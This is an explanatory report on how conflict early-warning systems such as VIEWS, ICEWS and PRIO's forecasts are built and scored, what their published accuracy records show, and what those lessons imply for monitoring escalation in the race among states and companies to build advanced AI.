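# What conflict early-warning systems teach about monitoring the AI race

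## How conflict early warning works, and what monitoring an AI race would mean

A conflict early-warning system regularly turns data into forecasts of political violence, early enough for someone to act on them. Most existing systems concentrate on violence inside countries, such as rebellions, fighting between militias, and massacres of civilians. In principle, the same procedure could warn when the competition among states and companies to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) is about to become more dangerous. Anyone who tries this can draw on about fifty years of experience in forecasting conflict.

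Work on forecasting violent conflict accelerated in the 1970s, according to *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022), a study the British government funded. The genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia led to new funding and new expert groups in the 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, European and American governments shifted attention and funds to counter-terrorism, and the Arab uprisings of the early 2010s caught many governments by surprise. The atrocities in Syria, Iraq and Libya then revived interest in forecasting conflict.

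Sweijs and Teer split the path from data to prevention into four steps. First, an analyst writes a warning when a measure of risk crosses a threshold the organisation set beforehand. Second, someone credible takes the warning to the people who can decide. Third, those people debate it. Fourth, diplomats, aid workers or local partners act. Statistics help mainly with the first step, so a system with excellent forecasts can still fail at any of the other three.

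### What goes in and what comes out

The most important input is past violence. Researchers record it event by event, mostly from news reports, and add up the events by country and month or year. Many forecasters use the record kept by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden. They also use economic and political data, such as income per head, population, infant mortality, the type of government and the share of people whom the state excludes from power. Mittermaier (2026), in *The role of theory in conflict prediction*, notes that choosing these data and making them fit together is often the largest part of the work.

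*ViEWS* (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019) describes the monthly routine of the political Violence Early-Warning System, VIEWS. The routine starts from a large table in which each row is one country in one month and the columns hold the predictors. One predictor tracks how long a country has been at peace, using the formula 2^(−m/12), where m is the number of months without conflict. A country scores 1 if it had fighting in the latest month, 0.5 after one peaceful year and 0.25 after two, so older violence counts for less but never drops to zero.

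Statistical models then identify which values in past rows tended to come before violence. The VIEWS team fits separate models on themes such as the economy, political institutions and protest, adds others that mix the themes, and combines the results into an ensemble. The 2018 version had 24 models at the country level. The team adjusts the combined probabilities to match how often violence occurs, then publishes them.

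Most of the economic and political data change slowly, so they are poor indicators of how this month differs from last. News text can fill that gap. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) draws on more than six million articles and summaries published since 1989. An algorithm sorts their words into 15 topics without any advance input about which topics should matter for war. The forecast uses monthly changes in each topic's share of a country's coverage, along with the record of past violence.

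A conflict early-warning system produces a number for a place and a period, which may be a probability or a death count. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* (2026) reported an American estimate of a 7.5% chance that India would see a new mass killing before the end of 2026. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025) published VIEWS forecasts of about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan for 2026. Someone still has to decide how high such a number must be to trigger a warning.

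### The main systems

| System | What it forecasts | Where | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Instability Task Force model | Serious political instability | Countries worldwide | 2 years |
| ICEWS | Five kinds of crisis, from rebellion to international crisis | 167 countries | 6 months |
| VIEWS | Deaths in conflicts that involve a state | All countries; small grid squares in Africa and the Middle East | 1 to 36 months |
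| conflictforecast.org | Any deadly violence, armed conflict, deaths per head | Over 170 countries; small grid squares | 3 and 12 months |
| ACLED CAST | Number of violent events | All countries and their provinces | Six periods of four weeks |
| Early Warning Project | Start of a new mass killing | 168 countries | To the end of the following year |
| Global Conflict Risk Index | Probability and intensity of conflict | 140 countries | 4 years |

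The oldest of these began in 1994, when the Central Intelligence Agency set up what became the Political Instability Task Force. A working paper from the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the task force's low public profile largely to its intelligence connections, but it published its global model in January 2010. Hegre and colleagues credit the task force with the still influential finding that a simple model with a few strong variables did as well as a complicated one, at least for predictions about whole countries over whole years.

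The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) also served the US government, and its intended users were American military commanders. Lockheed Martin's *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* describes software that turns news stories into records of who did what to whom, when and where, and scores how hostile or cooperative each act was.

VIEWS is a joint project of Uppsala University and PRIO. According to Sweijs and Teer, its users include the Swedish foreign ministry, the EU's diplomatic service and the United Nations. The economists Mueller and Rauh developed the forecasts on conflictforecast.org to predict outbreaks of conflict in countries that have been at peace. ACLED, which records political violence around the world, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST). According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system issues new forecasts every week, each with a high and a low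 scenario around the central estimate.

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum runs the Early Warning Project, which ranks countries by the risk that an armed group will begin killing civilians on a large scale. The Global Fragility Act of 2019, quoted in the project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025), lists this ranking among the indicators a US president may use to choose priority countries. The EU's counterpart, the Global Conflict Risk Index, uses 22 variables that change slowly and multiplies the probability of conflict by its likely intensity to give each country one score, according to the Joint Research Centre's *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning*. EU officials then add the judgement of country experts.

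The two American government systems have fared worst since. A new dataset, POLECAT, replaced the ICEWS event data in April 2023, according to Schrodt, one of its developers. The Center for Systemic Peace, which rates how democratic countries are, lost its task-force funding in February 2020 after a consultant wrote an algorithm to produce the ratings automatically. It is unclear whether the task force still makes forecasts. The other systems have been active more recently. VIEWS released a set of forecasts in April 2026 that runs to March 2029 (VIEWS 2026). The Early Warning Project's December 2025 assessment covers the period to the end of 2026, and CAST was publishing results at least until December 2025. The site conflictforecast.org was on a monthly schedule in 2024, and the EU was promoting its index to officials in March 2025.

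*A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) compares such systems on their openness, key parameters and forecasts. (Rød and Hegre both helped to build VIEWS.) It finds that the parameters vary considerably, and differences in the definition of conflict can determine whether a system counts the same violence. Suppose 30 people die during a calendar year in scattered clashes between the army and a rebel group in a country of 40 million. The EU index counts this as a conflict because its threshold is 25 deaths in a calendar year. Conflictforecast.org defines "armed conflict" as 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month, so the clashes qualify only if at least 20 of the deaths fall in one month. The Early Warning Project does not count them because its threshold is 1,000 civilian deaths within a year.

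The systems differ just as much in how open they are. VIEWS publishes its forecasts, input data and procedures. The Joint Research Centre (2025) limits the portal for the EU index to staff of EU institutions and member states' ministries. Rød and colleagues call for more transparency in data and code. Without it, outsiders cannot check a system's record of past forecasts.

They also found that the systems largely agree on which countries face the highest risk. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because systems that share their main input tend to agree even where they are wrong. VIEWS, conflictforecast.org and the EU index all take their conflict records from the same Uppsala programme, and recent violence is a very strong predictor of more violence.

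### How to score a warning system

Scoring a forecast requires a clear definition of the event. A conflict forecast may predict *onset*, the start of a conflict where there was none, or *incidence*, whether any conflict, new or old, is under way. A war that begins in 2020 and lasts five years counts as one onset and five years of incidence. Incidence is much easier to forecast, because a country at war this year will probably be at war next year. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the two was forecast.

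Suppose a system watches 100 peaceful countries for a year and either warns or does not warn about each. The numbers are invented.

| | Conflict began | No conflict began | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System warned | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| System did not warn | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the event happens (10 of 100, or 10%). The *hit rate* is the share of events that the system warned of (8 of 10, or 80%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases without an event in which the system warned (18 of 90, or 20%). *Precision* is the share of warnings followed by an event (8 of 26, or 31%).

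So this system has a false-alarm rate of 20%, and 69% of its alarms are false. The first figure divides the 18 false alarms by the 90 quiet countries, and the second divides them by the 26 warnings. People often confuse the two, which makes the system look better than it is. A reader who sees "20% false alarms" assumes that four warnings in five come true, but an official who receives the warnings would see only 8 of the 26 come true.

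The gap widens as the event gets rarer. The Wire reports that historically one or two countries a year have seen a new mass killing. Suppose the invented system covered 168 countries, two of which had a new mass killing, and its hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same. It would catch 1.6 events on average and raise about 33 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in twenty would be right.

Another measure, the *AUC* (area under the curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen real event a higher risk score than a randomly chosen quiet case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 10 events and 90 quiet cases in the table make 900 possible pairs. In 576 of them, the system correctly warned about only the event. In 36, it warned about only the quiet case. The other 288 are ties, which count half, so the total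 is 720 out of 900, an AUC of 0.80.

The invented system has an AUC of 0.80, well above guessing, even though more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how often a user will see false alarms. The percentage of correct calls is an even worse guide, because the system gets 80 of 100 countries right, while one that never issued a warning would get 90.

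### Carrying the idea over to AI

An AI race is competition in which states or companies speed up AI development, or accept more risk, because of what they believe rivals are doing. A company is racing if it drops a month of safety testing because it expects a competitor to launch first, even if the competitor has no such plan. Bringing a release forward because customers want the product is ordinary competition.

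In an AI race between states, governments compete through subsidies, military programmes, limits on the sale of advanced chips, and secrecy about results. Companies compete through release dates, spending and the time they allow for testing. Each kind of race can intensify the other. A government that fears falling behind another country may be less strict with its own companies, which gives those companies a reason to encourage the fear.

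In late 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three American frontier developers (companies that build AI at or near the highest current capability). Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download and run, which are some months behind the leading American models. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so outside observers learn about the state of the competition late.

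Rivalry among these companies and their governments is already under way, so a warning that it will begin would be useless. Instead of new wars, a system monitoring the AI race would forecast *escalation*, a defined rise in the intensity of the competition against a stated baseline. Conflict researchers can count deaths, and they have records of well over a hundred countries going back to around 1990. An AI race has only a handful of participants and a few years of history, and it has no equally obvious unit of measurement.

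Whether a warning system is worth building under those conditions depends first on whether anyone can forecast escalation better than by guessing. If someone can, it also depends on how many false alarms would come with each correct warning, and on whether a government or company would act on a correct one. Conflict researchers call decision-makers' failure to act on warnings they receive the *warning-response gap*.

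## How often published conflict forecasts have been right

Statistical models forecast armed conflict far better than guessing, but they compare much less favorably with a simple rule, such as expecting the coming year to look like the last one. A model's measured accuracy also depends on how its makers tested it.

Most published accuracy figures come from tests on past data. Researchers fit a model to the years up to 2000, for example, then count its correct predictions for 2007 to 2009. Such tests can overstate a model's accuracy, because the researchers can keep adjusting it until it does well on years whose outcomes they already know. Ward, Metternich and colleagues warn in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (2013) that this is especially likely with few cases, many variables and a short record. An AI race would have all three problems.

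Forecasts published before the event are a harder test, since nobody can adjust them afterwards. They are also rarer, partly because checking them can take years.

### The forecasts PRIO published in 2011

In 2011, researchers at PRIO published the probability of internal armed conflict in every country for every year up to 2050. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) describes their model, which they fitted to records from 1970 to 2009 of how countries moved between peace, minor conflict and major conflict (more than 1,000 deaths in a year). The predictors included population, infant mortality, education, oil, ethnic divisions, and past conflict in the country and its neighbours.

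The forecasts came from a simulation described in PRIO's *Conflict Prediction*. The model gives each country a probability of conflict for the coming year, and a random draw based on that probability decides whether the country has a conflict. A simulated conflict raises the risk of further conflict in that country and its neighbours. The program then updates the other predictors from published projections, such as those of the United Nations, and repeats these steps for the next year. After many runs, a country's forecast for 2018 is the share of runs in which it had a conflict that year.

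Before publishing, the team tested the model by fitting it to data from 1970–2000 and forecasting 2007–2009. The AUC was 0.937, close to the perfect score of 1. A decade later, *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compared the published forecasts for 2010–2018 with what had happened. Two of the three researchers had helped make the original forecasts.

| Probability that counts as a warning | Hit rate, past data | Hit rate, 2010–2018 | False-alarm rate, past data | False-alarm rate, 2010–2018 |
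|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 63% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 30% or more | 79% | nearly 70% | 8.5% | 3.5% |

With a 50% threshold, the model caught almost two in three conflicts in the tests but fewer than one in three in the published forecasts. False alarms also fell. With a 30% threshold, the published forecasts did about as well as the tests had with a 50% threshold. The model therefore distinguished dangerous countries from safe ones roughly as well as expected, but its probabilities were too low.

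One likely reason is that the model projected a fall in the share of countries with an internal conflict, from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050. It projected an especially strong decline in Western Asia and North Africa, the region that includes Libya and Syria, where wars began in 2011. In *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (2021), the academic version of the check, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk acknowledge that the model failed to predict some important regional shifts and report that it did worse on minor conflicts than on major ones.

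Most of the warnings were right. The check does not directly give the share of warnings that were correct, but the 2009 base rate allows a rough estimate. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 cases, each covering one country in one year, have a conflict. At the 30% threshold, the model would catch about 105 of the 150 and raise about 30 false alarms, so nearly four in five warnings would be correct. At the 50% threshold, about nine in ten would be correct.

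These numbers look much better than those of the invented system in the previous section, mainly because they measure incidence, so a war already under way in 2009 could count as a hit for every year it lasted. The model also forecast some changes correctly. Nygård and colleagues count a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the end of the one in Sri Lanka among its successes. It also identified most of the minor conflicts that later grew past 1,000 deaths a year, including those in Niger and the Central African Republic.

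The model missed the wars in Libya and Syria. Both followed the political upheavals of the Arab Spring, and the model had no variable for upheaval. It used infant mortality, schooling and population, which barely change from one year to the next.

For the same reason, the model often predicted where a war would happen but seldom when. Its forecasts hardly change when its inputs are nearly constant. The probability it gave for war in the United States, for example, stayed at around 10% every year from 2010. A country with a steady 12% chance of a new war each year has about a two-in-three chance of at least one war within nine years, so calling it dangerous is correct. But its yearly forecast never crosses a 30% threshold and doesn't indicate which year a war will start.

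More detailed data have not removed this weakness. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) forecast monthly deaths in small squares of Africa and the Middle East. They report that their models, like other systems, predict where deaths will occur better than when.

### Models built for the American government

Goldstone and colleagues (2010) reported that the Political Instability Task Force's global model forecast instability two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. Bowlsby and colleagues (2020) tested the model on newer data and found that its performance had fallen.

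Even if the 80% figure is right, most of the model's warnings may have been false. If the figure means that the model correctly classified 80% of the countries that became unstable and 80% of those that stayed stable, it wrongly flagged 20% of the stable countries. The invented system in the previous section had the same false-alarm rate, and more than two-thirds of its warnings were false. The real model's share of false warnings could well have been higher, because serious instability is rare.

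The later decline is the more important finding for anyone building a new system. A model can pass a test on data it has never seen and still become less accurate later, because the causes of instability change. Mittermaier and colleagues list these changes among the basic limits of conflict forecasting, alongside poor data and the rarity of the events being forecast.

A model that explains past wars well may still forecast badly. Fearon and Laitin's 2003 study of why civil wars begin is one of the most cited works in political science. Ward and colleagues tested its main model, which used data up to 1999, on the years 2000 to 2009. That decade had 40 new civil conflicts in 1,310 country-years. With a 10% probability threshold for warnings, the model caught 15 of the 40 and raised 245 false alarms, so about 6% of its warnings were right. Raising the threshold to 50% eliminated the false alarms,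 but the model then caught only two conflicts.

This test was somewhat unfair. Fearon and Laitin wanted to explain wars rather than predict them, and their data stopped in 1999. Ward and colleagues also let each country's probability accumulate over every year of peace, so the number of warnings was bound to grow over the decade. Still, the AUC over the whole period was only 0.65. Several of the model's variables had a statistically significant link to civil war, but this was not enough to make the model useful for warning.

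Ward and colleagues then presented their own model, built partly under ICEWS, the US military's crisis-warning project. It works month by month and adds news-based counts of hostile acts between governments and their opponents, from demands and threats to killings. It also uses infant mortality, the type of government, the share of people excluded from power, and hostile acts in neighbouring countries.

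The team tested the model on months it had not been fitted to. With a 50% threshold, the model caught 199 of 286 conflict months and raised 33 false alarms in 1,781 peaceful months. That is a hit rate of 70%, a false-alarm rate of 1.9% and a precision of 86%. Lowering the threshold to 5% raised hits to 261 but added 130 false alarms.

Those are excellent figures, but they come almost entirely from conflicts that were already under way. Four new conflicts began during the test months. The model gave Senegal a 26% probability of conflict in the month its conflict began, and Nigeria 11%. For Syria and Libya it gave about 0.04%, or less than one chance in 2,000. At the 50% threshold it would have warned of none of the four. Its estimates for Syria and Libya were just as low for the month after the fighting started. (New conflicts in peaceful countries are a problem for every system, and a later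 section deals with them.)

### VIEWS's check of its own forecasts

VIEWS began publishing monthly forecasts in July 2018, when it covered Africa. In *ViEWS2020*, Hegre, Bell and colleagues (2021) compared the forecasts published up to December 2019 with the violence that followed.

They used two measures that need no threshold: the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise the warnings are as the threshold falls and the hit rate rises. A perfect model scores 1 on both. The second is the stricter test for rare events because guessing scores only about as much as the base rate, so a model cannot do well merely by being right about the many quiet cases.

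VIEWS's published forecasts did roughly as well as its earlier test forecasts for 2015–2017. This held for countries and for small grid squares, and for all three kinds of violence that VIEWS then forecast. PRIO's 2011 forecasts had matched their tests less closely, but VIEWS was forecasting only 1 to 18 months ahead, so the world had less time to change.

There is also less evidence about the accuracy of the longer forecasts. The team could average results from 18 monthly releases to judge forecasts made one month ahead, but only one release was old enough to judge forecasts made 18 months ahead. For 2019, the team had to rely on preliminary death counts. Errors in these counts can distort both the forecasts and the assessment of their accuracy. At one point, a reporting error in the preliminary data raised the estimated risk in Ghana.

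The team acknowledged that its first version, in tests on 2016 to 2018, had overestimated the risk that existing conflicts would continue, as in Sudan, and underestimated the risk in countries without recent conflict, such as Eritrea. Its forecasts were also rarely confident, with very few probabilities above 75% or below 5%.

The team responded by dropping weak models, adding others designed to pick up new conflicts, and giving more weight to the models that performed best. On the same past data, the new version raised the precision-recall score for conflicts involving a state from 0.838 to 0.864. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (zero is perfect), fell from 0.097 to 0.075. The new version also gave probabilities much closer to 0% or 100%, clustering around 2% for peaceful months and around 90% for conflict months.

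### Whether the models beat a simple rule

None of these results show how much the modelling adds. Someone without a model could predict that current wars will continue, and would usually be right. Scoring this kind of rule alongside the models would show whether the models do better, and by how much.

The VIEWS team has run two forecasting competitions. In the first, researchers forecast how the number of deaths in African conflicts would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Most of the models did worse on common measures of error than a forecast of no change, according to Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. The models often failed to predict outbreaks of violence in places that had been peaceful.

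The organisers also drew more hopeful conclusions. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War…* argues that complex models are perhaps the best individual tools available for predicting conflict deaths, and that a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. Both points can be true even though most entries did worse than the no-change forecast. When the average entry is worse than that forecast, a combination can beat the average entry without beating the forecast.

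Part of the trouble was asking for a single number. An expected 1.2 deaths in a month could mean that one or two people will probably die, or that there is a 1% chance that 120 people will die, which is the kind of risk an early-warning system is meant to catch. So for the second competition, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025, the organisers asked each team for a full range of possible death counts with their probabilities. PRIO counted 13 teams and 23 models at the June 2024 deadline and put their forecasts online before the results were known.

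The main score in this competition works like an average error in deaths, so lower is better. It rewards forecasters for stating their uncertainty accurately. Suppose a country has an equal chance of no deaths or ten. A forecast that assigns those odds scores 2.5 whichever happens, while a forecast of exactly five deaths scores 5.

The organisers scored several simple rules the same way. The most important, called Conflictology, treats each of the past 12 months as equally likely to repeat. If a place had 11 months without deaths and one month with 40, Conflictology gives an 11-in-12 chance of no deaths and a 1-in-12 chance of 40. It uses no information about the economy, politics or the news.

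According to PRIO, by February 2025 Conflictology ranked ahead of all 23 models, both for countries and for small grid squares. Two models were close behind for countries, one by Randahl and Vegelius and the other by Brandt. For grid squares, the nearest were the models by Mittermaier and colleagues.

Those standings covered only part of the forecast year. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the competition has since ended and that monthly and overall scores are on a public leaderboard. Mittermaier and colleagues say that their models finished first among contributions for grid squares. Conflictology was a benchmark, not a contribution, so finishing first does not by itself mean that the models beat it.

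Mittermaier and colleagues also tested their models on the six years before the competition, against five simple rules: Conflictology, a forecast of no deaths anywhere, a forecast centred on the latest month, a version of Conflictology that includes neighbouring squares, and one that draws on the past 20 years. The table compares their main model with the best-performing rule each year, to show how large the advantage is when a good model wins.

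| Year | Model's error | Error of the best simple rule | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 4% |

The model scored best every year, but never by much. Even a forecast of no deaths anywhere was only about 1% to 14% worse.

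Mittermaier and colleagues reasonably argue that such small gaps hide real differences in quality. Fewer than 0.4% of the monthly observations for these squares contain any deaths, so a forecast of zero nearly everywhere scores well, and a few months with very high death tolls dominate the total. Across the six years, the model's average error rose and fell almost exactly with the number of people killed, which explains why 2021 and 2022 look so bad. The team ran an experiment with simulated data and concluded that small differences in score probably reflect sizeable differences in accuracy. When they ranked the forecasts country by country and kept only the countries and years with some violence, their models clearly beat the simple rules.

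Simple rules can also fail badly. In 2023, the forecast based on the latest available month had an error of 9.75, about 45 times the model's, because it projected exceptionally high death counts into a much calmer year. Conflictology's error that year was more than double the model's. In four of the six years, Conflictology did worse than forecasting no deaths at all. The ranking of models and rules depends heavily on the year, which makes Conflictology's lead in the live competition harder to interpret. The organisers had warned from the start that a single year would provide limited data for judging the models.

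### Newer models tested against VIEWS

Several researchers have since used VIEWS as a benchmark. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) gives an example from the Kenya-Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 grid squares, each about 55 kilometres across. Only seven squares had that many, so at least 12 of the 19 forecasts were too high and precision was at most 37%.

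The VIEWS map looked much like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence, with high numbers where most people had died and medium numbers all around. It showed the right general area, but an aid agency using it to decide which districts to prepare would have had to cover more than twice as many squares as necessary.

Schincariol's own model, ShapeFinder, forecast eight such squares. It represents the past year of violence as a three-dimensional shape, with two dimensions for location and one for time. It then searches the historical record for similar shapes and bases its forecast on what happened next in those cases. One match for the Kenya–Somalia border came from Algeria, and another from Mali and Niger. A user can look up these cases and judge whether the comparison makes sense, which is impossible with most complex models. The border is a single example, chosen to illustrate the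 problem ShapeFinder is meant to solve, but Schincariol also reports better accuracy than VIEWS in a wider comparison covering Africa and the Middle East.

*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports a similar result for a model called HydraNet. The model uses only the place and time of past violence, yet it beat the 2020 version of VIEWS on the main measure for all three kinds of violence. That version of VIEWS also had data on protests, geography and much else. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, also claim that their model clearly beat VIEWS on forecasts one to twelve months ahead. They found that slow-moving factors added little to short-range forecasts once the model had data on recent changes.

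These comparisons may favor the new models, because the people who built each model also ran the test, and researchers seldom publish a new model that loses. The system HydraNet outperformed was also several years old. But ShapeFinder and HydraNet use only data on past violence, and each did better than a system with far more data. These results and Conflictology's lead in the live competition suggest that most of what anyone can currently forecast about conflict can be forecast from the recent record of violence.

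### The figures side by side

The table gathers the results that include a warning threshold. VIEWS mostly uses scores that do not need one, so only its Kenya–Somalia example appears. The precision figures for PRIO are the rough estimates explained above, which assume that 15% of countries have a conflict. The systems forecast different things, so the rows are not a ranking. Fearon and Laitin's model has by far the lowest precision, but it and the Task Force's model are the only ones here that were scored only on forecasting the start of conflicts, not their continuation.

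| System | What it forecast | How far ahead | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIO, 50% threshold | Conflict under way in a country | 7–9 years | 63% | 3.0% | about 79% | Past data |
| PRIO, 50% threshold | Same | Up to 8 years | 30% | 0.6% | about 90% | Published forecasts |
| PRIO, 30% threshold | Same | 7–9 years | 79% | 8.5% | about 62% | Past data |
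| PRIO, 30% threshold | Same | Up to 8 years | nearly 70% | 3.5% | about 78% | Published forecasts |
| Task Force model | Serious instability | 2 years | over 80% accuracy claimed | – | – | Past data |
| Fearon and Laitin's model, 10% threshold | Start of a civil conflict | 1–10 years | 38% | 19% | 6% | Past data |
| Ward and colleagues (partly ICEWS), 50% threshold | Conflict under way in a month | Up to 6 months | 70% | 1.9% | 86% | Past data |
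| VIEWS, Kenya–Somalia border | More than seven deaths in a grid square | First half of 2023 | – | – | at most 37% | Published forecasts |

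## Why new conflicts and wars between states are hardest to forecast

Most accurate forecasts so far have predicted that existing wars would continue. That skill is of little use for monitoring an AI race, which has no long record of repeated outbreaks and is partly a contest between two great powers, the United States and China. The closest precedents are new conflicts in peaceful countries and wars between states, and forecasters predict both poorly.

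### The hard problem

Countries that have just stopped fighting often start again. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2019) found that the risk of a new outbreak was above 30% in the quarter after a conflict ended. The risk then fell steadily, and after ten quiet years it was below 1% per quarter.

A forecaster can therefore do well by warning about every country that was recently at war, but officials already know those countries are dangerous. They would learn more from a warning about a country that has been peaceful for a decade. Mueller and Rauh call predicting conflict in such countries the hard problem.

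Part of the difficulty is that a low base rate reduces precision, the share of warnings that prove correct. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 3% in both kinds of country. These two rates are invented, but the base rates are close to the real ones.

| | Recently at war | Quiet for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Outbreaks | 300 | 10 |
| Outbreaks the model warned of | 90 | 3 |
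| False alarms | 21 | 30 |
| Precision | 81% | 9% |

Real models have the further problem that their best predictor, time since the last conflict, can do little to distinguish one long-peaceful country from another.

Mueller and Rauh tried to fill the gap with 3.8 million news articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Economist and BBC Monitor, which translates foreign media into English. They included an article if its title or opening paragraph named a country or its capital. A topic model like the one conflictforecast.org uses then sorted the words into 15 topics and calculated each topic's share of a country's coverage.

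The topic shares and the country's conflict history were the inputs to a random forest, which averages the forecasts of several hundred decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a conflict last quarter or whether terrorism takes up more than a certain share of the news. Each branch ends in a group of similar cases, and the tree's forecast is the share of them that led to an outbreak. Questions about conflict history usually came first and questions about the news came later, so the news mattered most for countries without recent violence.

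Mueller and Rauh made rolling forecasts using only the information an official would have had at the time. They fitted the models to everything known up to early 2000, forecast the next quarter, added that quarter's news and conflicts, and repeated the process until the end of 2017. They scored the models only on outbreaks, so correctly predicting that a war would continue did not count. The table shows their results for outbreaks of armed conflict, defined as at least 50 deaths in a quarter, within the next year.

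| | All countries | No armed conflict for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, conflict history only | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| AUC, news only | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| AUC, both | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Precision at hit rates of 10–50%, both | 60–80% | 10–20% |

In countries that had long been peaceful, at least four in five warnings were false, even when the model issued so few that it missed at least half of the outbreaks. That is still much better than guessing. With a risk below 1% per quarter, a random warning would come true within a year less than 4% of the time.

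News coverage also shifted in unexpected ways before deadly violence broke out in long-quiet countries. Military topics took up about 1.3 times their usual share of coverage, while stories about daily life fell by almost 30%. Standard variables such as infant mortality and political institutions never improved the forecasts. This is mildly encouraging for monitoring the AI race, which gets plenty of news coverage but has no obvious equivalent of the slow-moving statistics that conflict researchers rely on.

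A revision of the paper by Mueller and Rauh (2021), also titled *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, used monthly data, counted any month with a battle death as conflict, and found a sharper contrast. The risk of relapse was close to 40% in the month after violence stopped and about 0.2% per month after ten years without conflict. Almost 90% of outbreaks came within two years of the previous conflict.

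Across all countries, conflict history alone gave an AUC of 0.92, and adding the news did not raise it. In the hard cases, history alone scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, and adding the news raised this to 0.79. For forecasts a year ahead, the overall AUC was 0.96, which on its own looks nearly perfect, but the AUC for hard cases was only 0.73.

The journal article by Mueller and Rauh (2022) keeps the same approach, with more than four million articles, a topic model and a random forest. It also keeps the calculation of what acting on the forecasts would cost and save, which is relevant to setting an alarm threshold. The 10–20% precision comes from the 2019 version, while the 2021 revision reports its main results as AUC.

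Individual cases show that some errors are worse than others. In 2014 the model's risk estimate for Lesotho rose sharply during a political crisis that included gunfire and an alleged coup attempt. UCDP recorded no outbreak, so this counts as a false alarm, although the danger was real. In Belarus, the estimate jumped only after UCDP recorded an outbreak in August 2020, too late to help prevent it. For Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimate was high long before violence began, which made it a useful warning even though it predicted the month poorly.

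More detailed data do not necessarily improve these forecasts. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2019) used unusually detailed data on Colombia and Indonesia, but its models still predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly. A system monitoring the AI race would have to forecast escalations too.

The hard problem may also distort what governments do. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* suggests that they are tempted to concentrate on countries where violence has already started, because they can be fairly sure the risk there is real, even though it is too late to prevent the outbreak.

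### Forecasting wars between states

Wars between states are even rarer, and forecasting them requires predicting what two governments will do to each other. Most of the systems described so far track conditions inside countries, which are little help in predicting a confrontation between two governments.

Chadefaux (2014), in *Early warning signals for war in the news*, blamed earlier failures on the lack of detailed measures of tension between countries, and built a weekly risk index from a century of newspaper articles. Old newspapers are useful because they record how people understood events before anyone knew which crises would end in war. Chadefaux's earlier summary of the project describes data on 166 countries and a test on all recorded wars within and between states since 1900.

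Chadefaux reported that the index could predict the start of wars using only information available at the time. This is some of the best evidence that tension shows up in the news before fighting starts. But the data included only a little over 200 wars in more than a century of weekly observations, so even a good index could produce mostly false alarms.

A more recent attempt was less successful. In *Catching the trigger?*, a master's thesis written with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), Herlé (2023) tried to predict disputes in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Most such disputes never become wars, so they are more numerous than wars and should be easier to study. The thesis covered pairs of countries month by month from 1995 to 2014, combining 11 slow-moving variables with 268 monthly counts of news events from ICEWS.

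The models did well at identifying months in which a dispute was under way and fairly well at predicting how serious a dispute would be at its worst, but badly at predicting when a new one would begin. Herlé judged the onset models too weak to use in an early-warning system in any capacity. Surprisingly, the ICEWS counts did not improve any of the forecasts, although they were supposed to capture the short-term changes that the slow variables miss.

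The onset models were inadequate even on a test that was easier than real forecasting. Peaceful months vastly outnumber months with disputes, so Herlé discarded most of the peaceful months and tested the models on equal numbers of each. On such a test, a model with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would have a precision of 80%. If only one month in 100 had a dispute, the same model's precision would be about 4%.

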